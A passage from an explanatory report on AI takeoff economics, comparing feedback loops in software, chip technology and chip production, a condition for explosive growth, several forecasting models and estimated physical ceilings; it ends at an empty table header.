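The first feedback channel is technological, because an advance in one research field helps the others. For example, better software makes more AI workers possible, some of them design better chips, and those chips then run more AI software researchers. The second channel is economic. AI workers also produce goods and services, and firms spend part of the extra income on chips, other machines and research.

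Without AI workers, the economic channel is weak because there are soon too few people to use new machines. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain that AI changes this by letting capital do some of the work of people. For example, a firm that cannot hire another engineer can buy chips to run an AI engineer.

Of the three loops described earlier, the software and chip-technology loops belong mainly to the technological channel. The chip-production loop belongs to the economic channel, where higher output pays for more chips.

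### Adding up the loops

The condition for explosive growth comes from following a small increase in the AI workforce around the network. Suppose the workforce grows by 1% and AI does 5% of the tasks in hardware research. Research effort in that sector rises by 0.05%. In the past, each 1% of extra research has improved hardware by about 5%, so hardware improves by 0.25%, and the same spending on chips now supports 0.25% more AI workers. The other three sectors add their own contributions. Growth is explosive if the contributions together exceed the original 1%:

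$$f_{\text{software}} + 5f_{\text{hardware}} + 0.53f_{\text{general}} + f_{\text{output}} > 1$$

Each *f* is a sector's automation share, meaning the fraction of its tasks that AI performs, and the number in front of each *f* is the sector's weight.

For software and hardware, the weight is the returns to research, *r*. The software value of 1 is conservative compared with the central estimates for language models and computer vision. Output has a weight of 1 because 1% more output pays for 1% more chips.

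General research has returns of only about a third, since new ideas outside computing have become much harder to find. Its weight is higher because better technology raises output twice, first directly and then through investment of the extra output in machines and buildings. The version of the condition in Paul Luk's *Discussion of “Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?”* (2025) accounts for this second effect by dividing by α, labour's share of income. Dividing a third by roughly 60% gives a weight close to 0.53.

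The table shows what each sector contributes in three cases.

| Case | Software | Hardware | General research | Output | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.33 |
| 60% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 60% of software research, 10% of hardware research, 5% elsewhere | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.18 |

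The second case falls just short of the threshold. Automating another 5% of hardware research has the same effect as automating another 25% of software research, and either would take it well past the threshold. If AI worked in only one sector, it would have to do 20% of hardware research or 100% of software research to reach the threshold. If it did the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough.

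According to the summary article, automating a hardware research task has about ten times the effect of automating a task in producing final goods, but the weights in the condition give a factor of five. The intended comparison may have been between hardware and general research, for which the ratio is roughly ten.

Automation also raises growth below the threshold, and the effect increases steeply as the sum approaches 1. If a 1% increase in the AI workforce leads to another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on, the increases add up to 2%. If each increase is instead 0.9 times the previous one, they add up to 10%. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of the tasks in every sector would double the economy's steady growth rate, and that automating another 5 percentage points would make growth explosive.

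*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic models, reaches a similar result for production alone. If machines can do all the work of making goods and more machines, output grows exponentially even if technology doesn't improve, just as an output share of 100% brings the sum to exactly 1. If the machines also improve, their numbers might double in one year and triple in the next.

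### How much the weights matter

The low 13% threshold depends mainly on the hardware weight. Discussing an earlier draft, Luk points out that the threshold would rise to about 22% if the returns to hardware research were 2 instead of 5. Lower returns are likely, since AI supplies only the thinking in hardware research and chips are approaching physical limits.

If hardware returns are 2 instead of 5, the three sums in the table become 1.18, 0.78 and 0.88. The third case is no longer explosive, but the first still is, because software research contributes most of its sum. With hardware returns kept at 5 and software returns lowered to 0.83, the estimate from computer chess, the first case comes to 1.16. With both low values it comes to 1.01, which is too close to the threshold to support any prediction.

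These calculations show how a broad loop can accelerate when a software-only loop would not. If the software return is 0.83, a small contribution from hardware and the wider economy could be enough to make the broad loop accelerate.

### Whether growth explodes, and when

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation of the first case in the table, calibrating it to recent trends in AI progress. Simulated output reached infinity within six years. The condition does not determine how soon this happens, because its only inputs are the labour share, the returns to research and the automation shares. It can hold whether factories take ten days or ten years to build.

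The time to a singularity also depends on how far the sum exceeds 1. As a rough illustration, we can treat the whole network as one loop in the standard research equation, with λ equal to 1 and a first doubling that takes six months. The model then reaches infinity in about three years at a strength of 1.33, five years at 1.18, and 37 years at 1.02. Davidson and colleagues likewise say that growth just above the threshold might take many decades to diverge. The single loop is too simple to check their six-year result, but it shows why crossing the threshold may not change much at first.

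Delays matter most when the loop cannot keep its pace without the slower sectors. In the third case, hardware contributes 0.50 of the total strength of 1.18, but only once the better chips are in use. Until then, software has a strength of only 0.60, so its progress slows unless extra chips arrive from elsewhere. In the first case, software alone has a strength of 1.00, so it can keep its pace while the new hardware is in production and accelerate when that hardware arrives.

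The six-year figure is therefore better as an illustration of strong feedback than as a forecast. As Ord showed, any minimum cycle time rules out a literal infinity. Davidson and colleagues call the calibration a back-of-the-envelope exercise and say that physical constraints on building compute will help determine whether an explosion happens and how fast. The condition also has no separate term for the chips that experiments need. If software research stalls without more chips, automating all the thinking in that research would contribute less than the full weight of 1.

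The economic channel also depends on people continuing to reinvest. Trammell and Korinek find that, under standard assumptions about savers, the saving rate could not fall quickly enough to prevent explosive growth once machines can replace labour and keep improving. Natural resources are a firmer limit. In one of their examples, the supply of land is fixed and land earns 5% of income, so output grows exponentially rather than explosively, but about 20 times as fast as technology improves.

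### Tasks that hold back the rest

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks act as bottlenecks. The six-year simulation leaves out bottlenecks by using an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1, at which enough AI work can make up for any shortage of human work.

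Many economists think the true value is lower. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may depend on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". They start from William Baumol's 1967 observation that sectors with fast-rising productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy. As farming became far more productive, food became cheap, and people spent more of their income on services that had improved much less. Luk makes a similar point about AI, that if people still want other people to provide care and company, spending will shift towards those services as everything else gets cheaper.

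In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. They eventually do almost everything, yet growth stays steady and the owners of capital receive only about a third of all income. The automated goods become so cheap that their share of the economy stops rising. The few tasks left to people are expensive and limit total output. Aghion and colleagues show that the same mechanism can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

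This argument has some historical support. The model with an elasticity of 1, from the economist Joseph Zeira, predicts that growth and capital's share of income both rise as automation spreads. Aghion and colleagues point out that both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Bottlenecks could explain that stability, but so could the economy creating new tasks for people as fast as machines took over old ones.

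Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on these "weak links". They calculate how much output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at some of the economy's tasks and nothing else changed:

$$\text{gain} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Here *s* is those tasks' share of the economy and σ is again the elasticity of substitution. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less at their preferred value of 0.3. If AI became infinitely productive at a third of the economy, roughly the share of cognitive labour, output would rise by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, rise by half if σ is 0.5, and more than triple if σ is 0.75.

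These results describe a one-time gain and leave out what unlimited software would do for research, so Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. They run the simulation once with machines improving as they have across private business, and once with machines everywhere improving as they have in the computer industry.

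| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly productivity growth | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Remaining tasks automated per year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Strength of feedback (explosive above 1) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Infinite income | After 2100, if machines can take over every task | Around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

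In the computer-industry version, the explosion takes roughly 40 years, even though the strength of feedback is about twice the threshold. Both models put the threshold at 1, but they measure strength differently. The weak links explain much of the gap between the 40 years in this model and the six in the other. If 3% of tasks always needed people, growth would eventually fall to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at those tasks.

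Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, draws the same lesson from an example from research. Computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will not accelerate until AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

The slow acceleration result depends on some doubtful measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic". If private business actually automated at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the lower limit on machines' lead over people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

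The model is also poorly suited to studying a takeoff that starts in AI companies. It treats the automation of research and ordinary production as a single process, so AI research cannot get far ahead of the rest of the economy. The simulations are more informative about how soon AI would transform the economy as a whole.

### Can automation outpace the bottlenecks?

Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter. As the AI workforce grows, each additional AI worker adds less to output because the remaining human tasks become relatively scarce. They call this "endogenous dampening" and argue that AI can offset it by taking over new tasks fast enough.

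The next table shows how fast that might have to be. In this example, AI starts with 5% of a sector's tasks, σ is 0.5 and the human workforce stays the same size. AI's weight is the percentage by which the sector's effective labour rises when the AI workforce grows by 1%. In the original condition, this weight equals the automation share.

| Size of AI workforce | AI's weight if it still does 5% of tasks | Share of tasks AI must do to keep a weight of 5% |
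|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 62% |

If AI takes over no new tasks, a tenfold increase in its workforce removes most of the feedback from partly automated sectors. The third case in the earlier table, with 60% of software research and 10% of hardware research automated, falls from 1.18 to about 0.19. The first case falls only from 1.33 to about 1.03, because fully automated software research has no human tasks left to slow it down.

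Taking over new tasks can prevent this, as Davidson and colleagues say, but AI would have to do so very quickly. If the AI workforce grew tenfold a year, as effective compute for training recently has, AI would have to take over about 10% of the remaining tasks in the first year, 24% in the second and 43% in the third to keep a weight of 5%. Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry version starts at 4% a year.

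Software research might keep up, given how quickly AI has taken over coding at Anthropic, although writing code is only part of research. Hardware research and physical production are much less likely to keep up because many of their tasks need robots or slow experiments. If those sectors lag far behind, the sum will stay close to the returns to software research alone. Whether progress accelerates will then depend on whether those returns are slightly above or below 1.

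## What software-only and economy-wide models assume and predict

The condition for explosive growth doesn't specify timing, so forecasting takeoff speed requires a model of AI progress over time. Some models simulate only the software loop, with the supply of chips fixed or set in advance. Others let AI raise economic output, which then pays for more chips and research. Their results are hard to compare because the software-only models predict what AI can do, while the economy-wide models mostly predict how fast output grows.

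### Software progress on a fixed stock of chips

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what happens once AI can do all the research at an AI company, with compute held fixed. Their result depends on how much software progress speeds up when the company first deploys its AI researchers, the returns to research (*r*), and how far software can improve before it reaches a ceiling.

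They think there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress here means what hardware and software together have recently delivered in a year, but software alone has to produce the gains. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year and software efficiency threefold, three years of progress is a thousandfold gain, which software alone would normally take more than six years to deliver.

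The initial speedup can matter as much as *r*. The table shows how much software efficiency improves in the first year after full automation, using the standard research equation with λ equal to 1, no ceiling and a normal pace of threefold a year.

| Initial speedup | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 11-fold | 27-fold | 119-fold |
| 10 times | 197-fold | 59,000-fold | Unlimited within seven months |

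A tenfold initial speedup with an *r* of 0.9 gives about a 1,300-fold gain within the year, while a threefold speedup falls short of a thousandfold gain even with an *r* of 1.2. Software could therefore compress three years of progress into one even while software progress was slowing down. The dispute about whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips affects this model mainly through the initial speedup, which would be small if most of the new AI researchers had to wait for experiments.

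The ceiling is the most speculative input. The researchers estimated it by asking various people how much more efficient than the human brain AI software could become, then having others review the answers. One of the researchers, replying to a reader, agreed that the range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A higher ceiling would probably raise the chance of ten years' progress in one year more than the chance of three years' progress in one year, because three years' progress is a thousandfold gain, which may be possible even under a fairly low ceiling.

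### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from today's partly automated research instead of full automation. Compute and the number of human researchers follow projected paths that AI cannot change. AI speeds up research by writing the code for experiments and by improving "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. A shortage of compute for experiments soon limits the gains from faster coding, but better taste makes each experiment more useful. The model leaves out any help AI gives to chip research, chip production or the wider economy.

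The output is a series of milestones. An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

The forecasters originally used METR's time horizon to set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, which made the results sensitive to assumptions about how that horizon grows. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures model. Changing one of them, which determines whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's model has only eight parameters, but it does not separate taste from coding, so its creator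 uses it to predict when AI will automate research, not how fast AI will improve afterwards.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a method they prefer, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the speedup minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. A 2x speedup would become 3x after one doubling, then 5x, then 9x, until it reached the level expected of an Automated Coder.

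The group's forecasts changed a lot within a year. In December 2025 the new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because it had AI speeding up research less before that point. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

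The November change followed an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a speedup of about 1.7 times from AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of the change but still put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

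These are mostly forecasts of when a takeoff starts, and they combine the model with the forecasters' own judgement. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, come closer to estimating how long it lasts. In February they found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's one-year takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. But this assumes that progress lags the scenario by the same proportion after automation as before it. People were still doing most of the research in 2025, so that year's pace is weak evidence of how strong the software loop will be without them.

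### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's earlier model, published in 2023 as *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, included the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as an early formal model of AI takeoff. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. The median estimate was about three years.

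In this model, companies spend more on chips and training each year, at rates the user chooses, and spending rises faster once AI is clearly valuable. Larger training runs and better algorithms increase effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks. AI then speeds up software research, hardware research and ordinary production, and all three increase effective compute further.

How long takeoff lasts depends heavily on what Davidson calls the FLOP gap (FLOP stands for floating-point operations, a count of calculations). This is the difference between the training compute at which AI starts to significantly affect the economy and the amount at which it can do everything. If the gap is four orders of magnitude and effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing it takes four years. Feedback shortens this time, but a wide gap also gives the slower hardware and economic channels more time to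 contribute.

### How GATE connects AI to the economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* also uses the FLOP gap, but it lets spending respond to the benefits of AI. An imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research to make people as well off as possible over time. The investment increases effective compute, which automates more tasks and raises output, so the planner has more to invest.

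Automation rises steadily with each order of magnitude of effective training compute. Suppose that AI starts with 5% of tasks, full automation takes 10<sup>36</sup> operations, and the FLOP gap is again four orders of magnitude. AI starts to take over more tasks at 10<sup>32</sup> operations and can do about 53% at 10<sup>34</sup>, halfway across the gap. The remaining human tasks limit output because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1.

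Slow construction enters the model as a higher price. The paper says chip factories often take 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, and it uses this to justify steeply rising costs for anyone who expands quickly. Rearranged, its formula for the average price of new computing hardware, relative to the normal price, is

$$\frac{(1+ax)^{\chi}-1}{\chi a x}$$

where *x* is the compute added per year divided by the existing stock, *a* sets how soon expansion becomes expensive, and χ sets how steeply the price then rises. With *a* at 1 and χ at 3, which are invented values, adding compute at a rate that would double the stock in a year costs 2.3 times the normal price. Adding ten times the existing stock costs 44 times the normal price.

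This is a poor substitute for a delay, because the planner gets the chips as soon as it pays for them. A rich enough economy can therefore avoid a two-year wait by spending more. The difference may not matter much in a slow transition, but in a takeoff that lasts months it could make the model's hardware grow far too quickly. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch, called its assumptions about these costs controversial, though he valued having "a starting point to argue about".

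Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, the world economy can grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do about 50–70% of tasks. For comparison, they cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years.

They also tested three assumptions that slow growth: AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers cannot move to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. With all three included, output still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and growth becomes explosive at around full automation. The finding that partial automation could greatly raise growth is therefore fairly robust within the model.

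The dates are much less reliable. The default simulation has the world economy growing by 23% a year in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. It also has the planner investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. Adding the brakes on research benefits and investor confidence reduces this only to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it is at least as good a reason to distrust the model's timing, because spending drives AI progress in *GATE* and real investors spend far less than the planner.

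| Model | Set in advance | What feeds back | Delays and limits | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Fixed compute, initial speedup, returns to research | Better software supplies more AI research labour | Ceiling on software | About a 60% chance of over three years' AI progress in under a year |
| AI Futures model | Future compute and human staff | AI improves coding and research taste | Shortage of compute for experiments | Forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |
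| Davidson's 2023 model | Growth of spending, FLOP gap | AI speeds up software research, hardware research and production | Limits on spending growth, tasks left to people | About three years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
| *GATE* | FLOP gap, returns to research spending, cost of fast expansion | Output pays for chips and research | Rising chip prices, tasks left to people, technical ceilings | Economic growth above 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks |

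### One jump in research automation, two results

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens if AI suddenly becomes able to do all AI research and existing chips can run ten times as much research labour as the human staff supplied. In their simulation, software progress speeds up immediately, and each further gain in efficiency lets the chips run more AI researchers.

In *GATE* almost nothing happens. Leaving out the ceiling, it uses the standard research equation with money in place of labour:

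$$g_S = \theta\,\frac{I^{\lambda}}{S^{\phi}}$$

where *S* is software efficiency, *I* is the money spent on software research, θ is a constant, and φ takes the place of β. A dollar buys the same amount of research whether people or AI do the work, and however cheap the AI becomes. The jump affects the model only as the automation of a few more of the economy's tasks. If that raised world output by 0.1%, and research spending kept its share of output, software progress would speed up by about 0.1% with λ at 1.

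The difference grows as software improves. If *r* is 1.25, the figure *GATE* cites for software, then after a thousandfold rise in efficiency, keeping up the original pace takes about 250 times as much research input (1,000<sup>1/1.25</sup>), because ideas are harder to find. But a fixed stock of chips can now supply a thousand times as much AI labour, which is four times the amount required, so with λ at 1 progress is four times as fast.

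In *GATE*, research spending would have to rise 250-fold to keep up the pace, and the money has to come from world output. This is why Potlogea and Ho say software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the economy were allowed to grow at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion, as people usually describe it, is not possible in the model.

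The two models can therefore give opposite answers even with the same *r*, because they make different assumptions about whether better AI makes AI research cheaper. Changing λ in *GATE* would not remove this difference, because with constant spending its software progress slows down for any positive φ. *GATE* is no evidence against a software intelligence explosion, because its equations leave out the feedback that would cause one. *GATE* says that using total spending avoids tracking human and AI labour separately. This simplification is reasonable in a study of economic growth, but it removes the main reason for expecting AI companies to pull ahead of the economy.

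If robots made chips much faster, the two results would reverse, with *GATE* showing more effective compute and more automation and Davidson and Houlden's simulation staying the same. Leaving out chip growth matters little in an explosion that lasts a few months. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, new chips would add little to a thousandfold software gain in the first year. Over five years they would multiply compute by about 390, and a model with fixed compute would leave out most of what was happening.

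### Where AI's economic value will come from

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary work across the economy, and that many people expect too much from automated research. Heads of AI companies, by contrast, often present faster science as AI's greatest benefit.

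Part of the argument is historical, since organised research explains only a modest share of past growth in output per worker, less than investment in machines, buildings and other capital. Research is also a small part of paid work. Potlogea and Ho put the world's total labour compensation at around $50 trillion a year, and AI that did everyone's job could earn much of that without making any discoveries.

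Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. Scientists reason about abstract problems, but they also handle equipment, supervise people and adapt to unexpected events. An AI that could do all this could probably do most other jobs too, and companies would use it for them. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect broad automation to be well under way by the time AI can do research without people.

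The explosion condition partly supports them. Under this condition, automating a given share of ordinary production adds about twice as much feedback as automating the same share of research outside computing. But hardware research has five times the weight of production, so conclusions about research in general may not apply to the research that improves AI.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to doubt the historical part of the argument. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. The paper predicts that if this continues after AI matches human researchers, a century of technological progress will happen in less than a decade. Past growth came from a slowly expanding research workforce, so it might greatly understate what a rapidly expanding one could achieve.

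Diminishing returns weaken this reply but do not refute it. If the returns to general research are about a third, as in the explosion condition, technology doubles only when cumulative research input rises eightfold. AI could easily supply eight times the thinking, but it would have more trouble supplying eight times the laboratories and clinical trials.

The point about equipment and supervision is also weaker for AI software research than for medicine or chemistry, because software research is nearly all computer work. An AI might automate most of it and still be unable to run a hospital laboratory. Erdil and Barnett argue separately that a shortage of compute for experiments would slow the software loop. That claim bears directly on takeoff speed, but it does not depend on where AI's economic value comes from.

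AI research can greatly speed up AI progress even if it accounts for little of the economic value AI produces. Suppose AI does $2 trillion worth of ordinary work in a year and $20 billion worth of AI research. Broad automation is then worth 100 times as much, but the research could still double the pace of AI progress, because the field employs few people compared with the rest of the economy. Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about value, we can't infer from their conclusion whether *r* is above 1 or how long a training run will take.

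Their argument has two consequences for AI progress. Broad automation would speed up AI through the hardware loops, because revenue from ordinary work would pay for more chips, though making those chips would take time. And if AI cannot fully automate its own research until it can do most other jobs, the software loop will reach full strength later than many forecasters expect. It could still run just as fast then, and the company running it would probably have far more chips.

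## Which loop comes first and where each one stops

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to be doing most ordinary jobs by the time it can run AI research without people. Forethought expects nearly the opposite order, with AI taking over software research first, chip research next and chip production last. If Forethought is right, AI could change a great deal before robots build any factories.

### Why software would come first

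Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can directly observe how their own staff do it. Automating it also benefits these companies soonest, because better software improves AI within months. Chip research is also mostly thinking, but its tasks are more varied, and checking many of its results requires a physical experiment. Chip production requires physical work along the whole supply chain, and robotics has advanced relatively slowly.

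Events so far fit the start of this sequence. Binder wrote in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, while TSMC still cannot find enough workers for its American factories. But writing code is only part of research, and AI may take much longer to become good at choosing what to investigate.

The argument from quick gains is weaker, because it applies only to people whose main aim is faster AI progress. A company that wants revenue has a strong reason to automate physical work, since a capable robot could pay for itself in weeks at today's wages. Companies have not done so mainly because robots cannot yet do most physical tasks.

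Companies might automate chip design at about the same time as software research, and chip manufacturing research years later. AI already helps design chips but has done much less of the manufacturing research at TSMC and ASML. Forethought points out that even if AI took over software and chip research on the same day, software would drive progress first because its cycles are shorter.

### What could change the order

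Early progress in robotics could put chip production first, but only if robotics had a long lead. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average. Output cannot grow much faster than current trends until manufacturers open new factories. A shortage of high-precision reducers, a type of gearbox, also limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times present output, though Epoch AI expects this limit to rise. Running around the clock, 500,000 robots would work about as many hours as two million people. They could help build chip factories, but not also run the mines, power stations and machine works that supply those factories.

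Robotics would be more likely to get that lead if software research proved hard to automate, or if governments restricted it. Ord suggests that the dangers of AI improving AI might justify enforced pauses or monthly limits on capability gains. Such rules would slow the software loop but might not affect robot factories.

Chip production could also speed up before robots replace human workers, because the first stage described in *The Industrial Explosion* has AI directing those workers and needs no advance in robotics.

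The first loop that AI fully automates may not be the first to make progress accelerate. Hardware research has the largest weight in the condition for explosive growth described earlier, so a modest contribution from AI to chip research could be enough to meet that condition while people still did much of the software research. The effect would take longer to appear because factories would first have to make the improved chips.

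Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, thinks the idea of an intelligence explosion is not very useful. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he compared it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". The comparison is a fair warning against explaining a broad transformation by one of its inputs. But there is more reason to single out intelligence than horsepower, because AI can do research that improves AI, whereas horsepower could not design a better engine.

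### The chances of acceleration

Forethought estimates a 50% chance that full automation would make software progress accelerate. The chance of acceleration rises to about 75% when chip technology is included, and to 90% with all three loops. These estimates, like Forethought's figures for the separate loops, leave out human obstacles such as regulation, so the overall chances are lower.

If each wider combination of loops succeeds whenever a narrower one does, the figures imply a 25% chance that acceleration needs chip technology but not chip production, a 15% chance that it needs all three loops, and a 10% chance that it does not happen even with all three.

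Forethought's combined figures are lower than its separate ones might suggest. It gives chip technology a 65% chance by itself and chip production 80%. If the three outcomes were independent, at least one of the first two loops would succeed about 83% of the time, and at least one of the three about 97% of the time. Even then, the chances would be higher than this, because two loops that are too weak separately can be strong enough together. The lower combined figures make sense if the loops tend to fail for the same reasons, such as ideas becoming harder to find in every field. But the estimates are so rough that the difference may not be meaningful.

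The estimate for chip production also rests on different evidence, mostly the argument that robots can build more robots rather than measured returns to research. Scarce minerals could undermine that argument, since they might become harder to extract with each doubling. Forethought replies that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past, although past economies did not double every year.

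### How the ceilings were estimated

Acceleration has to end at some limit, and the further away that limit is, the faster progress can become. If the returns to software research stayed at 1.2 until software reached its ceiling, progress would become about three times faster over three orders of magnitude of improvement, ten times faster over six, and a hundred times faster over twelve.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its authors call a rough research note, estimates a ceiling for each loop. It measures hardware by energy, so that the three quantities multiply:

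$$\text{effective compute} = \text{energy} \times \text{calculations per joule} \times \text{software efficiency}$$

Chip production raises the first, chip technology the second and software research the third.

| Loop | Starting point | Assumed limit | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10<sup>29</sup> calculations to train human-level AI | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> calculations | 9–15, midpoint 12 |
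| Chip technology | 10<sup>13</sup> calculations per joule | 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per joule | About 6 |
| Chip production on Earth | 0.1–0.3% of present electricity | 10–30% of a supply 3,000 times larger | About 5 |
| Chip production using the whole sun | As above | A further billion times more energy | About 14 |

The software estimate starts from human learning. By adulthood, a person's brain has done the equivalent of roughly 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Forethought assumes that the first AI to match top human researchers will need 10<sup>29</sup> for its training, a figure it gets by extending the growth in training compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4. That AI would learn less efficiently than a person, which leaves room for a 100,000-fold improvement.

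Forethought adds another four to ten because it should be possible to learn better than people do. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution had to build the brain out of living tissue by blind search. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that, if brains follow the same rules as AI models, a brain would need about 10,000 times more data than it receives in a lifetime to make the best use of its computing power.

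The first five orders of magnitude depend on how much computing the first human-level AI requires. If it needs only 10<sup>27</sup> calculations, the gap to human learning shrinks to three orders of magnitude and the total to about ten. The rest of the total is mostly guesswork. The uncertainty in the software ceiling is six orders of magnitude, as large as the whole estimate for chip technology. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses an even wider range, from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

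The chip-technology ceiling comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. A joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures. A calculation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses 8 bits, and Forethought allows about two more for the steps in between. At 10 bits per calculation, the ceiling is 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per joule, about three million times what today's chips achieve. Most of that gain would need a new type of chip technology. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed this ceiling.

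For chip production, Forethought supposes that AI's share of electricity could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by 3,000, for a combined factor of 300,000. The solar increase would require collecting much of the sunlight that reaches the ground, which people would probably not allow. Practical limits are much closer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that the largest training runs will meet power shortages and other obstacles after growing about another 10,000-fold.

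Together, the three loops could raise effective compute by about 23 orders of magnitude with energy from Earth, or 32 with the sun's entire output. If capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have so far, software could produce about four advances as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Chip technology could produce two more, and chip production between two and five.

### Why progress may stop sooner

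Ord argues that an intelligence explosion could level off well below any ultimate limit. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than some other kind of algorithm. Training data also lacks much of what people know but never write down. An AI system might become so complicated that it is hard to improve further. Two explosions starting from different systems could therefore stop at very different levels.

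Effective compute also measures only part of what people mean by intelligence. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current kinds of AI good at work that no program can score. An AI might reach the efficiency ceiling in mathematics and still give poor advice on a novel.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a simple example of how to allow for an early stop, treating software progress as equally likely to end at any doubling below its ceiling. With a ceiling of 12 orders of magnitude, the average gain would be six, with a one-in-four chance of stopping within the first three. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that a small burst and a large one both deserve serious attention.

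### Gradual, bumpy and rapid scenarios

Besides the bumpy and rapid scenarios described earlier, Forethought finds a gradual one fairly plausible. The table compares the loop strength, cycle time and ceiling of all three.

| | Gradual | Bumpy | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
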